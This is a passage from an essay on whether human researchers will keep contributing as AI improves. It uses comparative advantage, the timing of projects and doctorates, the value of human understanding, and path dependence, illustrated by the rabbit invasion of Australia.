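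The records don't show which teams used AI, and other things changed after 2022, including the end of most pandemic restrictions. If AI was the cause, it first reduced the number of people on each task but didn't replace them all. Bianchini and Coroama also cite an earlier argument by Agrawal and colleagues that AI can open a task to more people or close it to all but a few. It lets social scientists without technical training analyse data, but in theoretical physics it can suggest solutions that only deep experts can judge. A beginner could therefore lose the chance to contribute to a field years before its leading experts do.

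### Comparative advantage

Even if AI is better at every step of research, people can still add to total output by doing the steps where its lead is smallest. Economists call this comparative advantage. Suppose that in a day an AI can either design 100 experiments or check 10 designs, while a person can design two or check one. If the person spends the day checking a design the AI would otherwise have checked, the AI has time to design 10 more experiments, which is eight more than the person could have designed.

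| | Designs a day | Checks a day | Designs given up for each check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Person | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The AI is 50 times as fast as the person at designing and 10 times as fast at checking. But in the time each takes to do one check, the AI could make 10 designs and the person only two, so the person should do the checking.

Suppose a design is useful only after it has been checked. Working alone, the AI can produce at most 9.1 checked designs a day, by spending one eleventh of its time designing and the rest checking. If the person checks one design, the AI can spend a little more time designing, and the total rises to 10. If the person designs instead, the total rises only to 9.3. Someone who is worse than the AI at both jobs can therefore still raise output by 10% by checking.

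The gain is valuable only while AI capacity is scarce. The person's checking saves a tenth of the AI's day, so the laboratory could get the same gain by renting 10% more AI. In October 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day at list prices. If the AI in the example costs that much, the person's day of checking is worth $240. If AI prices keep falling 5- to 10-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues found, the same work would be worth $24 to $48 a year later.

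The time the AI spends supervising the person can eliminate the gain even sooner. If explaining a design and dealing with the reply takes more than a tenth of the AI's day, or 2.4 hours if it runs around the clock, the AI does better alone. If AI becomes 10 times as fast at both jobs, the limit falls to about 14 minutes.

In "We Won't Be Missed" (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo extends this reasoning to an economy in which computers can eventually do all valuable work and computing power keeps growing. He calls work "bottleneck" if the economy can't keep growing without it, and "supplementary" otherwise. In the model, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some of the supplementary work. People still earn wages, but their work can't be worth more than the computing power needed to replace it. Their share of total output shrinks towards zero, and output would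 hardly fall if they all stopped working.

If the model applies to research, people might never reach the last of the three end points, when adding a person to an AI team no longer helps. But their contribution would be a shrinking share of the total output. In the example above, a person raises the output of one AI by 10%, but that of a thousand AIs by only 0.01%.

People can still contribute when their share of the total is small. The average researcher, one of millions, already accounts for a tiny fraction of new knowledge. The person in the example adds the same 0.9 checked designs a day whether there is one AI or a thousand. But those extra designs will probably matter less once the AIs have found the best ones, and a laboratory could buy the extra designs for almost nothing. Comparative advantage may keep people contributing as long as somebody is willing to work with them, but it doesn't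 guarantee that their contributions will stay important or earn them a salary.

### Whether people help a stronger AI

The example assumes that the person's checks are as good as the AI's and that the two never disagree. In practice, they sometimes do, and the team has to decide which to believe. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI, and people working with AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than AI, but adding people tended to make the results worse when AI was better.

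The losses came mostly from tasks in which people chose between options. Combinations of people and AI did relatively better at creating things such as text, but few of the experiments tested this. The experiments were published between 2020 and 2023, before AI could do much research.

Statistics helps explain how a weaker partner can either help or do harm. Suppose an AI and a person both estimate the same quantity, and neither is consistently too high or too low. Let σ₁ be the typical size of the AI's errors, σ₂ the typical size of the person's larger errors, and ρ the correlation between them. The best weighted average of the two estimates gives the person a positive weight only if

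ρ < σ₁/σ₂.

If the person's errors are typically twice as large as the AI's, giving the person's estimate some weight can improve on the AI alone only when the correlation between their errors is below 0.5. When the errors are uncorrelated, the best weighted average gives the person a weight of one fifth, and its error variance is 20% lower than the AI's. Weighting them equally makes the variance 25% higher than the AI's. The losses that Vaccaro and colleagues found could therefore have come from people overruling a better AI too often, even if those people knew things that the AI did not.

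As AI improves, the best weight to give a person's judgment when combining it with the AI's shrinks. If the person's errors are 10 times as large as the AI's and unrelated to them, the best weight is about 1%, and the gain from including the person is also about 1%. People's contribution to human-machine chess teams seems to have shrunk in this way. The same change may take longer in research, because researchers still think less alike than models do, as Li and colleagues found.

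Most newer evidence from working research teams comes from places where AI is not yet better overall. OpenAI's researchers said people came up with most of the key ideas in GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Those working on safety and on post-training, which refines a model after its basic training, credited people with all the main ideas. Some who worked on basic training had developed ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said it had suggested important ones. Staff still thought they were better than AI at choosing which ideas to pursue, but one was not at all sure this would last.

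OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of the people on their team or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. By the first answer, a team of ten would be about as happy with six people and the agents as with ten people and no agents. The survey covers only coding agents, but it suggests that OpenAI's researchers think AI is still well short of parity by Cotra's test.

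These answers show that people help an AI that is weaker than they are at important parts of the job, which nobody disputes. A better test would compare a strong AI working alone with the same AI working with a researcher, on the same open questions, in a field where AI is already ahead. Proving stated conjectures would be a good place to start.

### Understanding as an aim of science

So far, people's contribution has depended on how useful they are for producing results. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, argue for human-led science on other grounds. They assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than people at the core tasks of science. They imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly but never explains its answers. People would rightly use its vaccines, but nobody could explain why they worked or carry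 on the work if the oracle were gone. Heidari and Mohseni conclude that such a world would have knowledge but lack lasting human understanding in the service of human ends, which science also exists to provide.

They use "understanding" to mean that people can explain a result, challenge it, and keep the skills to do both without depending on a particular AI. No one person has to understand everything, provided the scientific community does. Under their test, researchers may delegate a task to AI only if two conditions are met. The community must still be able to understand, defend and contest the results, and must keep the skills to do so. Accountable people must also decide which questions matter and what the findings mean for human goals.

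Under this test, AI could still propose questions, search the literature and check whether results reproduce. But researchers would make the final judgement about what their results mean, and a named person would be responsible for each question. Beginners would do much of the skilled work without AI until they were competent. Heidari and Mohseni cite an experiment in which people who learned a new programming library with AI's help understood it less well afterwards, without saving much time.

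Heidari and Mohseni also distinguish verified findings, which a person or machine has checked by an accepted method, from understood findings, which people can also explain and contest. Many of the proofs that OpenAI published in October are at best verified. They consider turning a verified finding into an understood one to be research itself, and they want funders to pay for it. If they are right, people will have more to do as AI makes discoveries faster.

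The most serious objection is that slower research could lead to more deaths. Heidari and Mohseni reply that doctors could use an AI's treatment as soon as trials showed that it worked, and explain it later. Doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without fully knowing how they worked. In exceptional emergencies, Heidari and Mohseni would even let AI carry out and interpret the research alone. But they admit that money spent on understanding a treatment that already works can't be used to find a new one. A society that accepts their aim could still decide to spend much less on understanding than they would like.

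Another objection is that scientists have always relied on things they don't understand, such as statistical software. Heidari and Mohseni answer that somebody else usually understands these things and can explain them or be held to account. Their example is the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with a computer that checked more cases than any person could. Mathematicians came to accept the proof partly because people had designed its strategy and understood the program. An AI's proof may have no strategy that any person understands.

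It is harder to show why people, and not AI, must do the understanding. Heidari and Mohseni give three reasons. Understanding is valuable in itself, it lets people notice and correct failures, including AI's, and a society can't govern itself if it doesn't understand what it is doing. The need to correct failures is the most persuasive now, because nobody can independently confirm that an AI will stay accurate in new areas or pursue human goals. They accept that this reason would weaken if people could confirm both. The other two would remain, but they depend on how much people value understanding and self-government.

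The case for people choosing which questions to research is stronger. Suppose an AI could predict perfectly what people would want science to study. Heidari and Mohseni compare this to predicting an election with certainty. Announcing the predicted winner would not replace the vote, because a government's authority comes from people deliberating and choosing. This gives people a permanent role in directing research, but much of that role belongs to the public and patients rather than researchers.

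Mathematicians have made a similar case for understanding. Heidari and Mohseni report that the Leiden Declaration, a statement of norms for using AI in mathematics, is founded on the value of understanding. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, the mathematician Matt Baker writes that for him "the main point of doing mathematics is to improve human understanding". He expects AI soon to be at least as creative as the most creative mathematician alive. But he says mathematicians have long used theorems as a proxy for other things they value, including understanding and training students to think, and that this worked while only a well-trained person could prove an important theorem.

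Baker also quotes Terence Tao, who warns that most problems in pure mathematics matter less for their answers than for the ideas people develop while looking for them. Tao thinks that if AI solves a problem too early, especially without revealing how, the result can be a net loss for mathematics. This is a good reason for mathematicians to keep working on some problems themselves. But if AI can also develop the ideas people would have found, the loss is to people's understanding and not to the supply of theorems.

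### Whether explaining AI's discoveries counts

Baker expects mathematicians to gradually become "facilitators and curators of knowledge", with AI as its main creator. Ted Chiang imagined a similar change across all the sciences in his 2000 short story "Catching crumbs from the table". The story is written as a journal editorial, 25 years after anyone last submitted original research. Enhanced "metahumans" make the discoveries and share them through a direct link to the brain that ordinary people lack. Some human scientists have left the field, and others interpret metahuman work. The journals print popular accounts that puzzle even the most brilliant people.

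Chiang's scientists have plenty to do, but Sohl-Dickstein would presumably say that their time to contribute had passed. His claim was about contributing "intellectually to the world", and whether explaining an AI's proof counts depends on what that means. An explanation doesn't usually establish anything that neither people nor AI had established before, but it does add to what people understand. The case for human understanding is that this contribution is worthwhile too, which is compatible with the prediction that people will soon stop making discoveries.

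Counting explanation as a contribution changes the meaning of "contribute", but not unreasonably. Scientists already value a good textbook or a simpler proof of a known theorem, although neither establishes a new result. Explaining a result can also lead to a new one, as when someone finds that the idea in a proof works elsewhere. As long as people do this better than AI, explanation is a contribution even in the original sense.

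However, AI may also learn to explain. Heidari and Mohseni accept that people can gain real understanding with AI's help. If an AI made every discovery and taught each one well enough for people to explain and challenge it, that would meet Heidari and Mohseni's condition on understanding, even though no person had added to knowledge. People would still have work to do as students, because nobody can understand a proof for someone else.

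Choosing the questions might also be a very small contribution. Jedlička points out in *Quo Vadis?* (2026) that a scientist's role can already shrink to setting an objective, prompting an AI and supervising it. The Anthropic employee who set Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis only chose a problem that was already famous. Deciding that a country should study a neglected disease is a more important choice, but the person who makes it doesn't need to be a scientist.

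Bottlenecks and comparative advantage answer the original claim more directly, because in both cases people still contribute to new results. But bottlenecks help researchers only until AI or robots can do the remaining steps, and comparative advantage could leave researchers with work that hardly matters. Researchers who mainly want to be the first to know something could therefore still run out of time, while those who mainly want people to understand the world could continue as long as AI's discoveries remain simple enough for people to follow.

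## Choosing a project while AI keeps improving

Researchers who expect AI to soon overtake them have to decide which projects are still worth starting. Sohl-Dickstein's rule is that a project should be shorter than the timescale of AI's exponential growth. If it would take longer, he says, it is better to wait and do it with a newer model. He admits, with apparent regret, that the rule does not favour slow, independent, open-ended exploration.

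### When waiting finishes a project sooner

A short calculation leads to the same rule. Suppose research speeds up exponentially at a rate r, so that a project that takes W months today would take W e^(−rt) months if it began t months from now. Suppose also that researchers have to keep the tools they start with. A project that begins after t months then ends at month

t + W e^(−rt).

Each month of waiting delays the start by a month but shortens the project by r times the time it would then take. Waiting therefore leads to an earlier finish as long as the project would take longer than 1/r, the e-folding time. The best wait is (1/r) ln(rW), after which the project takes exactly 1/r.

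If research speed doubles every year, 1/r is 17.3 months. Someone with a 36-month project would finish soonest by waiting 12.7 months. The project would then take 17.3 months and end at month 30, six months sooner than if they started now. Someone with a 12-month project would finish soonest by starting now.

Researchers in other fields had already worked out when it makes sense to wait for better tools. In *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999) assumed that the computing power a fixed sum buys doubles every 18 months. On that assumption, any calculation that would take less than 26 months on a current computer finishes earliest if it starts immediately. An astronomer with a 41.2-month calculation can wait a year, buy a better computer and still finish 3.25 months earlier than by starting now.

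Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, applied the idea to a voyage to Barnard's Star, six light years away, which a later, faster ship might reach first. According to Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, Kennedy assumed that speeds grow 1.4% a year, which makes any trip of less than about 72 years worth starting now. Heller found that record speeds had grown 4.7% a year since 1804, which cuts the limit to 22 years. The longest project worth starting therefore depends heavily on the growth rate.

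### Tools that improve during the project

Kennedy (2013) points out that a starship's crew can't upgrade their technology once they leave. Frenkel (2012), in *Simulations*, makes the same calculation for computer simulations but calls it "somewhat unrealistic" to assume that nobody upgrades the computer. That assumption is wrong for most research that uses AI, because researchers can switch to a better model soon after it comes out.

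Suppose they always use the newest tools. By month T they will have done as much work as they could do in (e^(rT) − 1)/r months at today's speed. Setting this equal to W gives the finishing time:

T = (1/r) ln(1 + rW).

In that case, a 36-month project that starts now ends after 19.5 months. Waiting to start never makes the project finish sooner, because it only removes the work that would have been done in the first few months.

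| Length at today's speed | Best wait if tools can't change | End if tools can't change | End if started now with upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | None | Month 12 | Month 9.1 |
| 36 months | 12.7 months | Month 30.0 | Month 19.5 |
| 60 months | 21.5 months | Month 38.8 | Month 25.9 |
| 120 months | 33.5 months | Month 50.8 | Month 35.9 |

Switching tools takes time, but the researcher with a 36-month project could lose ten months to switching and still finish before someone who waited for better tools and then used those throughout.

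Some projects can adopt only some of the improvements that arrive after they start. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) studied this for AI training in *The longest training run*. At the growth rates they used for hardware and budgets, a run should last no more than 9.1 months if the developer has to keep its original hardware, but up to 3.6 years if it can add new chips as its budget grows. However, the developer may have to commit to a training algorithm at the start, and once the calculation includes better algorithms, the limit falls to 10.2 months even with new chips. Research projects differ in the same way. A clinical trial can't change its drug halfway through, but a mathematician can give an unfinished proof to a new model. Sohl-Dickstein's rule is therefore sensible for projects like the trial and too strict for projects like the proof.

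Waiting can still save work, even when it delays the result. If the researcher with the 36-month project starts immediately, it takes 19.5 months of work. If the researcher waits 12.7 months and then uses the newest tools throughout, it takes only 12 months of work but ends 5.2 months later, at month 24.7. Waiting is worthwhile for someone with something else to do in the meantime.

At the start of 2025, an AI safety researcher had too many half-formed ideas to try them all. In *You should delay engineering heavy research*, the researcher suggested leaving those that need a lot of programming as written plans until AI agents can carry them out. If coding time halves every year, a project will take only a quarter as much coding time in two years. Looking back at five of their own papers from 2024, the researcher called half of them mistimed. One took a lot of engineering to test AI forecasters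 that were not yet good enough for the test to be very useful.

Researchers with several projects should usually start with the one AI helps least. Suppose two projects would each take 12 months at today's pace, and AI doubles the pace of work on one of them every year but doesn't affect the other. Starting with the unaffected project finishes both in 17.2 months, compared with 21.1 months in the reverse order.

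But work can also teach people things they will need later. Ethan Mollick spent years building teaching games at the Wharton business school. In *The Lazy Tyranny of the Wait Calculation*, he concludes that he could have waited, because GPT-4 made much of the custom software unnecessary. Yet he also says he could never have got AI to help build a game without that experience.

### Which doubling time to use

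The examples assume that research speed doubles every year, which nobody has shown. AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, doubles about every four months, but this doesn't mean that researchers finish projects faster. The table shows how much the limit depends on the measure used.

| Measure | Growth | Implied 1/r |
|---|---|---|
| AI time horizons | Double every 4 months | 5.8 months |
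| Research speed in the examples | Doubles every 12 months | 17.3 months |
| Value of technical workers' output, by their own estimate to METR | From 1.3x to 2x in a year | 28 months |
| Scientists' working speed, from the time they told Google's survey they saved | 1.2x over about three years | 16 years |

Someone using the first row would put off a seven-month project, while the last row would justify starting almost anything. The last row is the closest match for the rule because it concerns working scientists, but it averages over years when AI was much weaker, so it probably understates the present rate.

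Research speed also can't grow exponentially forever if some steps take a fixed time. If better AI can shorten a biology project by at most three months, it never makes sense to delay starting by longer than that.

Waiting is also risky because growth in research speed may stop. If the tools can't change during a project, a researcher who delays a 36-month project by 12.7 months finishes six months sooner than by starting immediately if research speed keeps doubling, but 12.7 months later if it stops growing. Waiting therefore brings the expected finishing date forward only if the chance of continued growth is above about 68%. Sevilla and colleagues think uncertainty favours shorter training runs, for the same reason that investors avoid tying up money when they don't know what will happen. A researcher can apply this by dividing a long project into parts that are useful on their own.

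### What an earlier result is worth

Even a project that finishes quickly may achieve little if AI would soon have produced the same result. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), and *Superintelligence odds and ends V* (Haggstrom, 2014) quotes him at length. Bostrom says a discovery makes information available earlier than it would otherwise have been, so the discovery's value is the value of having the information sooner, which can be much less than the value of the information itself.

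Suppose a person would publish a result in year T, and AI would otherwise find it in year A. If the result brings the same benefit every year, the person adds

A − T years of benefit,

or nothing if AI gets there first. If T is 2 and A is 5, the gain is three years. If A is 30, it is 28 years.

Nobody knows A, so researchers have to average over its possible values. Suppose T is 2 and A is equally likely to be 3 or 25. The gain is then one year or 23 years, and the average is 12. The long window (A = 25) supplies about 96% of that average. Even someone who gives the short window a 90% chance should expect about 72% of the project's value to come from the long one. Researchers choosing between ordinary projects should therefore care most about which would be better if the window is long.

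This weakens the case for fast projects. A project that takes four years instead of two adds nothing if AI arrives in year 3 and 21 years of benefit if AI arrives in year 25, an average of 10.5 years if the two dates are equally likely. The slower project is still better if its result is just 15% more valuable. If AI has an 80% chance of arriving in year 3, the slower project's result has to be about 29% more valuable, which is still not an unusual difference between two research projects.

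The calculation is different for work that matters most if AI arrives soon. Suppose a safety project is worth 10 years of the ordinary two-year project's benefit if the window is short, but only 2 if it is long. At even odds, the safety project is worth 6 and the ordinary project 12. At an 80% chance of a short window, the safety project is worth 8.4 and the ordinary project 5.4. The safety project becomes the better choice once the chance of a short window exceeds 70%. People with similar values can therefore reasonably choose different work if they disagree about how long the window will last.

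In a long window, other people may also find the result first. If a rival would publish in year 7, the 23-year gain falls to five years. Sohl-Dickstein tells researchers to ask how many others are working on the same thing, because even the first to publish have wasted their time if the result would have been found anyway.

The mathematician Haggstrom shows that this way of counting can have strange consequences. Two groups announced proofs of Parisi's conjecture on the same day. Suppose that without either proof, the next would have come ten years later. Neither group made the proof arrive any sooner, since the other had it too, but together they brought it forward by ten years. The puzzle is less troubling when choosing a project, because no one yet knows whether the other groups will succeed. If each group had an independent 50% chance of success, each could expect to bring the proof forward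 by 0.5 × 0.5 × 10 = 2.5 years, since it would make a difference only if it succeeded and the other failed.

The formula also assumes that people use a result as soon as they have it. A reader of Haggstrom's post gives the example of the Perron–Frobenius theorem, which is over a century old and, according to the reader, part of the basis for Google's search engine. Mathematicians could have found it 50 years later without delaying Google, but not 200 years later. If nobody would use a theorem before AI could prove it, proving it now has no practical benefit, though people may still value understanding it sooner. Publication can also delay use. One paper that Mollick began in 2006 appeared at the end of 2016.

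Bostrom concludes that some of the best minds should leave the eternal questions of mathematics and philosophy to more capable successors, and work instead on making such successors more likely to exist. He does not want everyone to do this, and his advice depends on the successors arriving fairly soon, because a 50-year delay in proving a theorem that people would use is a real loss.

### Work that may outlast the window

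Some results stay valuable even if AI surpasses people early, either because AI can't easily reproduce them or because people need them before then. Sohl-Dickstein suggests working on data, good practices and frameworks, new questions, and algorithms that improve with more computing power. He draws on Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", that general methods that use more computation are eventually the most effective, and advises researchers to avoid problems that larger models will solve before the researchers finish.

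Data keeps its value longest when the thing it records is disappearing. No later AI can interview the last speakers of a language after they have died or measure a glacier that has melted. Data that takes a long time to collect is also valuable, even if anyone could collect it later. If researchers start a ten-year health study in 2027 instead of leaving it for AI to start in 2031, the results arrive four years sooner, however intelligent the AI is. The rule about short projects is wrong here, because AI can't shorten the follow-up. Data that a laboratory could reproduce in a week has little lasting value. The writer Gwern, whom *You should delay engineering heavy research* quotes, thinks many current projects record nothing that would otherwise be lost, and offer at best two or three years of use before AI could have done them.

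A widely used standard, such as a file format or a way of measuring a disease, may survive even after AI can design a better one, because replacing it means changing every instrument and database that relies on it. A standard that few laboratories have adopted by then has almost no value, so a researcher with no influence over what laboratories adopt should probably choose another project.

The value of new questions is harder to judge. AI is still weak at choosing questions, but scientists already have a backlog of untested hypotheses, so a new question is valuable only if it is unusually good and nobody else would have asked it soon. Sohl-Dickstein recommends projects that a researcher can clearly justify but that make everyone "look at you funny" at first. This may help researchers avoid duplicating other people's work, though when an idea seems strange, it is usually because the idea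 is bad.

Work on the safety of early AI systems has a deadline. For example, a method for stopping an AI agent from breaking into other companies' computers is most useful before the agent does it, and later AI would come too late to develop it. However, findings about particular models go out of date quickly. *You should delay engineering heavy research* reviews a paper from a contest in which some teams attacked language models and others defended them, and doubts that the findings are still useful, because the models are obsolete. The results also have to reach the people who build AI, so a safety researcher with no way of reaching them may achieve less than the urgency of the subject suggests.

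Ord argues in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* that work on specific problems often benefits from waiting, because people can see the details of a danger better when it is close. Setting a field's direction and bringing more people into it benefit from an early start.

Training people takes years, so it is worthwhile mainly if researchers have a long time left to contribute. A student who learns today's programming tools may not need them for long. The ability to judge evidence should stay useful longer, because people will need it to challenge AI's findings even after they stop making discoveries themselves. Training others can also multiply a person's effect. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord describes how he and Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to donate to charity. Seventeen years later, more than 10,000 people had joined. Such long-term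 growth is of little help if AI takes over the work within three years.

### Whether to start a doctorate

Sohl-Dickstein quotes someone who expected AGI in three years but planned to finish a doctorate in two, take a temporary research post and then apply for faculty jobs. If the forecast was right, most of the plan would come after AGI arrived. He tells researchers to stop accepting a worse job now for the sake of a safe one later, because no option is safe.

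Delayed rewards are riskier when AI may replace researchers before the rewards arrive. Someone who starts a five-year doctorate in autumn 2027 will finish in 2032. An equal weighting of the fast, middle and slow forecasts gives about a 40% chance that AI research will still need people then. By 2038, when that person might get a permanent post, the chance is less than 30%. A reward that depends on researchers still being needed in 2038 therefore has to be more than three times as good as one available now to be worth waiting for. These figures are for AI research, and the chances are better in fields that depend on laboratory work.

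Ord argues for planning further ahead. Because well-informed people disagree so much about when AI will transform the world, he thinks everyone should plan for a wide range of dates. His own 80% range, given before forecasts moved in November, is 3 to 100 years. He recommends giving early AI somewhat more attention than its probability warrants, because people are least prepared for it, but warns that those already working on AI's risks may give it too much. He lists completing a doctorate, foundational research and training students among the slow projects that can be very valuable. He also recalls hesitating to write his book *The Precipice* in case AGI came too soon, and is glad he wrote it. But AI had not overtaken authors by then, so the book's success is little evidence of whether there is time to write another.

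The two kinds of advice can be combined. Let p be the chance that the window closes before the student finishes. Let L be what the doctorate costs in that case, compared with the student's best alternative, and let G be what it gains if the window stays open. The doctorate is worth starting if

p < G / (G + L).

If the gain from a useful doctorate equals the loss from a useless one, a doctorate is worth starting only if the chance that it will be useless is below 50%. If the gain is twice the loss, that chance can be as high as 67%. The gain is often larger, because a student who skips a useful doctorate may lose decades of better work, while one who takes a useless doctorate loses about five years. The loss could be larger for someone who would otherwise do urgent safety work immediately.

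Students can also leave if it becomes clear after one year that human researchers have little time left to contribute. Leaving at that point loses them about a fifth of what they would have lost by staying. With G equal to the original L, the doctorate is then worth starting as long as p is below 83%. But Ord warns that the uncertainty is unlikely to go away until AI is already transforming the world, so students shouldn't count on a clear signal to leave.

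Students can further reduce what they lose if the time to contribute is short by choosing the right doctorate. A doctorate made up of three separate year-long projects produces something useful even if it ends early, and the student can use better tools for each new project. A doctorate that depends on a single result in its fifth year is a much larger bet that human researchers will still be able to contribute by then. A student who mainly hopes to prove famous conjectures is also taking a bigger risk than one who wants to run experiments, since AI is already proving such conjectures.

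The loss, L, also depends on what else the student wants from those years. Mollick says he would not let a calculation about whether to wait stop him from doing anything he wants to do. L may be close to zero for a student who would enjoy spending five years learning mathematics even if AI proved every theorem first.

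## How much one researcher's choices matter

A short research window makes a person's choices unusually important only if early choices determine later outcomes. Sohl-Dickstein claims they do, writing that "small choices early in exponential growth have huge consequences." He tells researchers that their individual choices will determine AI's commercial, social and political landscape. He means choices such as which problem to study, where to work, whether to build models that people can interpret, and whether to describe a model's behavior as a capability or a risk.

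He gives nine historical examples. In 1980, engineers proposed a standard for email but not for chat. Scientists freely shared HeLa cells, human cells that keep dividing in the laboratory. A hobbyist wrote the Linux operating system. Settlers took rabbits to Australia. The other five are the Haber–Bosch process for making fertiliser, adding lead to petrol, Google's PageRank algorithm, the founding of professional bodies such as the American Medical Association, and academic peer review.

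### What exponential growth does to a head start

Exponential growth alone doesn't give early choices this power. Suppose two quantities double every year, and one starts at 100 and the other at 101. After ten years they have reached 102,400 and 103,424. The gap has grown from 1 to 1,024, which looks like a huge consequence, but the second quantity is still only 1% larger. The first will catch up to where the second is now in

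T × log₂(1.01) = 365 × 0.0144 = 5.2 days,

where T is the doubling time. If the quantities doubled every four months, the head start would be worth less than two days.

A contribution of a fixed size counts for more if it comes early, but even then it makes very little difference. Adding 1 to a total of 100 makes everything afterwards happen five days sooner, while adding 1 to a total of 10,000 makes it happen about 75 minutes sooner.

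If growth eventually hits a ceiling, even the 1% disappears. A slightly larger first shipment of rabbits would have filled Australia slightly sooner, but the final number of rabbits would have been the same.

Changing the growth rate has a larger effect, because the difference compounds. A quantity that grows 1% faster is 7% larger after ten doublings, which puts it about five weeks ahead. This is consistent with Sohl-Dickstein's advice to choose projects that "shift the trajectory" over those that cause a temporary change. But one person can rarely change the growth rate of a whole field by 1%.

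### When early choices last

Early choices can matter much more when each step makes similar steps more likely. Economists call this path dependence. A simple model is Pólya's urn, which starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely.

If the urn holds r red balls out of n, the expected share of red after the next draw is

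(r/n) × (r + 1)/(n + 1) + (1 − r/n) × r/(n + 1) = r/n.

The expected final share of red therefore always equals its present share, however many draws remain. At the start it is 1/2. If the first draw is red, the urn holds two red balls and one blue, so the expected final share rises to 2/3, and the chance that red ends up in the majority rises from 50% to 75%.

Later balls matter far less. Adding one red ball to an evenly divided urn of n balls raises the expected final share by

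1 / (2(n + 1)),

which is 17 percentage points when n is 2 but only half a point when n is 100. Influence in this model depends on how few balls the urn holds, not on how fast it is filling. A researcher therefore has unusual influence over a question that hardly anyone has worked on yet, even if AI as a whole is a large field.

The economist Brian Arthur applied this kind of reasoning to technology in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*. He showed that when a technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it, small events don't always average out and can decide which technology wins. *Path Dependence*, an article on EH.net, gives the example of a track gauge, which is more valuable to a railway when more connecting railways use it. Email is probably Sohl-Dickstein's best example of this, because a shared standard becomes more useful with every person who adopts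 it. People with different email providers can write to each other, while users of different chat apps mostly can't.

In one of Arthur's examples, the first person to adopt technology A gains 10, and the first to adopt B gains only 4. B improves faster with use and would become the better choice once more than 30 people had adopted it. But if each person looks only at their own immediate gain, everyone chooses A.

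In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, two other economists, Liebowitz and Margolis, accept that history constrains later choices but doubt that it often traps people in bad ones. They distinguish three cases. An early choice may last but do no harm, because the alternative was no better. It may turn out badly in a way nobody could have foreseen. Or people may have known that a better option was available and still failed to take it.

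Sohl-Dickstein asks researchers to be "intentional and thoughtful". Careful thought improves the outcome only when a careful person could identify the better option and other people would otherwise have missed it. If the options are equally good, thinking hard about them achieves nothing. If nobody can tell which is better, a researcher may have great influence but no way to know how to use it well.

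Liebowitz and Margolis think markets usually prevent such mistakes, because whoever owns the better technology can pay people to adopt it early. They calculate that if Arthur's example had 100 adopters, the owner of B could profitably spend up to 2,090 on attracting them, and the owner of A only 1,450. Early leads can also be lost. Sony's Betamax had the American market for home video recorders almost to itself for nearly two years, but VHS outsold it within months of going on sale there, largely because VHS tapes could record for longer.

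The best-known supposed trap is the QWERTY keyboard. The economist Paul David argued that it had survived because of its early lead, even though a better layout existed. Liebowitz and Margolis dispute this, and David accused them of distorting the history. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) summarises their case. Typewriter makers trained most of the early typists and could cheaply have taught them another layout. Around the Second World War, some companies offered to convert machines to the rival Dvorak layout for a very small fee, and few customers accepted.

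The argument about ownership is weaker for research than for video recorders, because nobody owns a research question or the definition of a dangerous capability, so nobody can profit by subsidising a better one. Bad early choices may therefore last longer in science than in markets. But scientists gain status by showing that an accepted approach is wrong, which gives them a reason to correct such choices.

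### Looking again at the examples

The rabbits are the example with the most detailed evidence. In 1859, Thomas Austin, an English settler in Victoria who wanted rabbits to hunt, received 24 from his family in Somerset. In *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia* (2022), Alves, Carneiro and colleagues analysed the genes of 187 rabbits, 62 of them from mainland Australia. They found that 57 of the 62, from places thousands of kilometres apart, came from a single stock, which they traced to the area around the Austin family's village. The rabbits had spread at about 100 kilometres a year, the fastest rate on record for an introduced mammal. Joel Alves drew much the same lesson as Sohl-Dickstein, saying in *DNA profiling solves Australian rabbit plague puzzle* (2022) that "the actions of just one person, or a few people" can devastate the environment.

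But the first five rabbits, listed among the settlement's livestock, had reached Sydney 71 years before Austin's. Historical records describe more than 90 other importations before his. People released at least 30% of those into the wild, and none spread far. Sohl-Dickstein describes the invasive rabbits as a food animal, which fits the earlier livestock that did not spread better than the rabbits Austin wanted to hunt.

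Alves and colleagues think Austin's rabbits succeeded because they were partly wild, whereas most earlier ones were domestic. Farmers had also improved conditions for rabbits by creating pasture and killing predators. The important choice was therefore which kind of rabbit to release, at a time when the land suited it. Rabbits released decades earlier had much longer to multiply but did not take over the continent.

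Someone else might have started the invasion if Austin hadn't. One rabbit from Cattai, near Sydney, seems to descend from a separate British introduction. Some New Zealand rabbits also descend from rabbits brought directly from Britain, though not from Austin's part of the country. If another shipment would have set off the same invasion ten years later, Austin's choice brought the damage forward by a decade. But the delay could have been much longer, because Alves and colleagues know of no other record of wild rabbits released on the mainland.

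Other invasive species with huge consequences reached Australia in ways that gave no one person such influence. Hunters released foxes near Geelong, not far from Austin's estate, at least five times between 1845 and 1873, according to *The genetic signature left by the range expansion of red foxes*. Australia now has more than 7.2 million foxes, and it would probably still have millions if any one of those hunters had changed their mind. *Genetic evidence for plural introduction pathways of the invasive weed Paterson's curse* describes a plant that people brought in repeatedly over two centuries, on purpose as a garden flower and probably by accident in animal feed.

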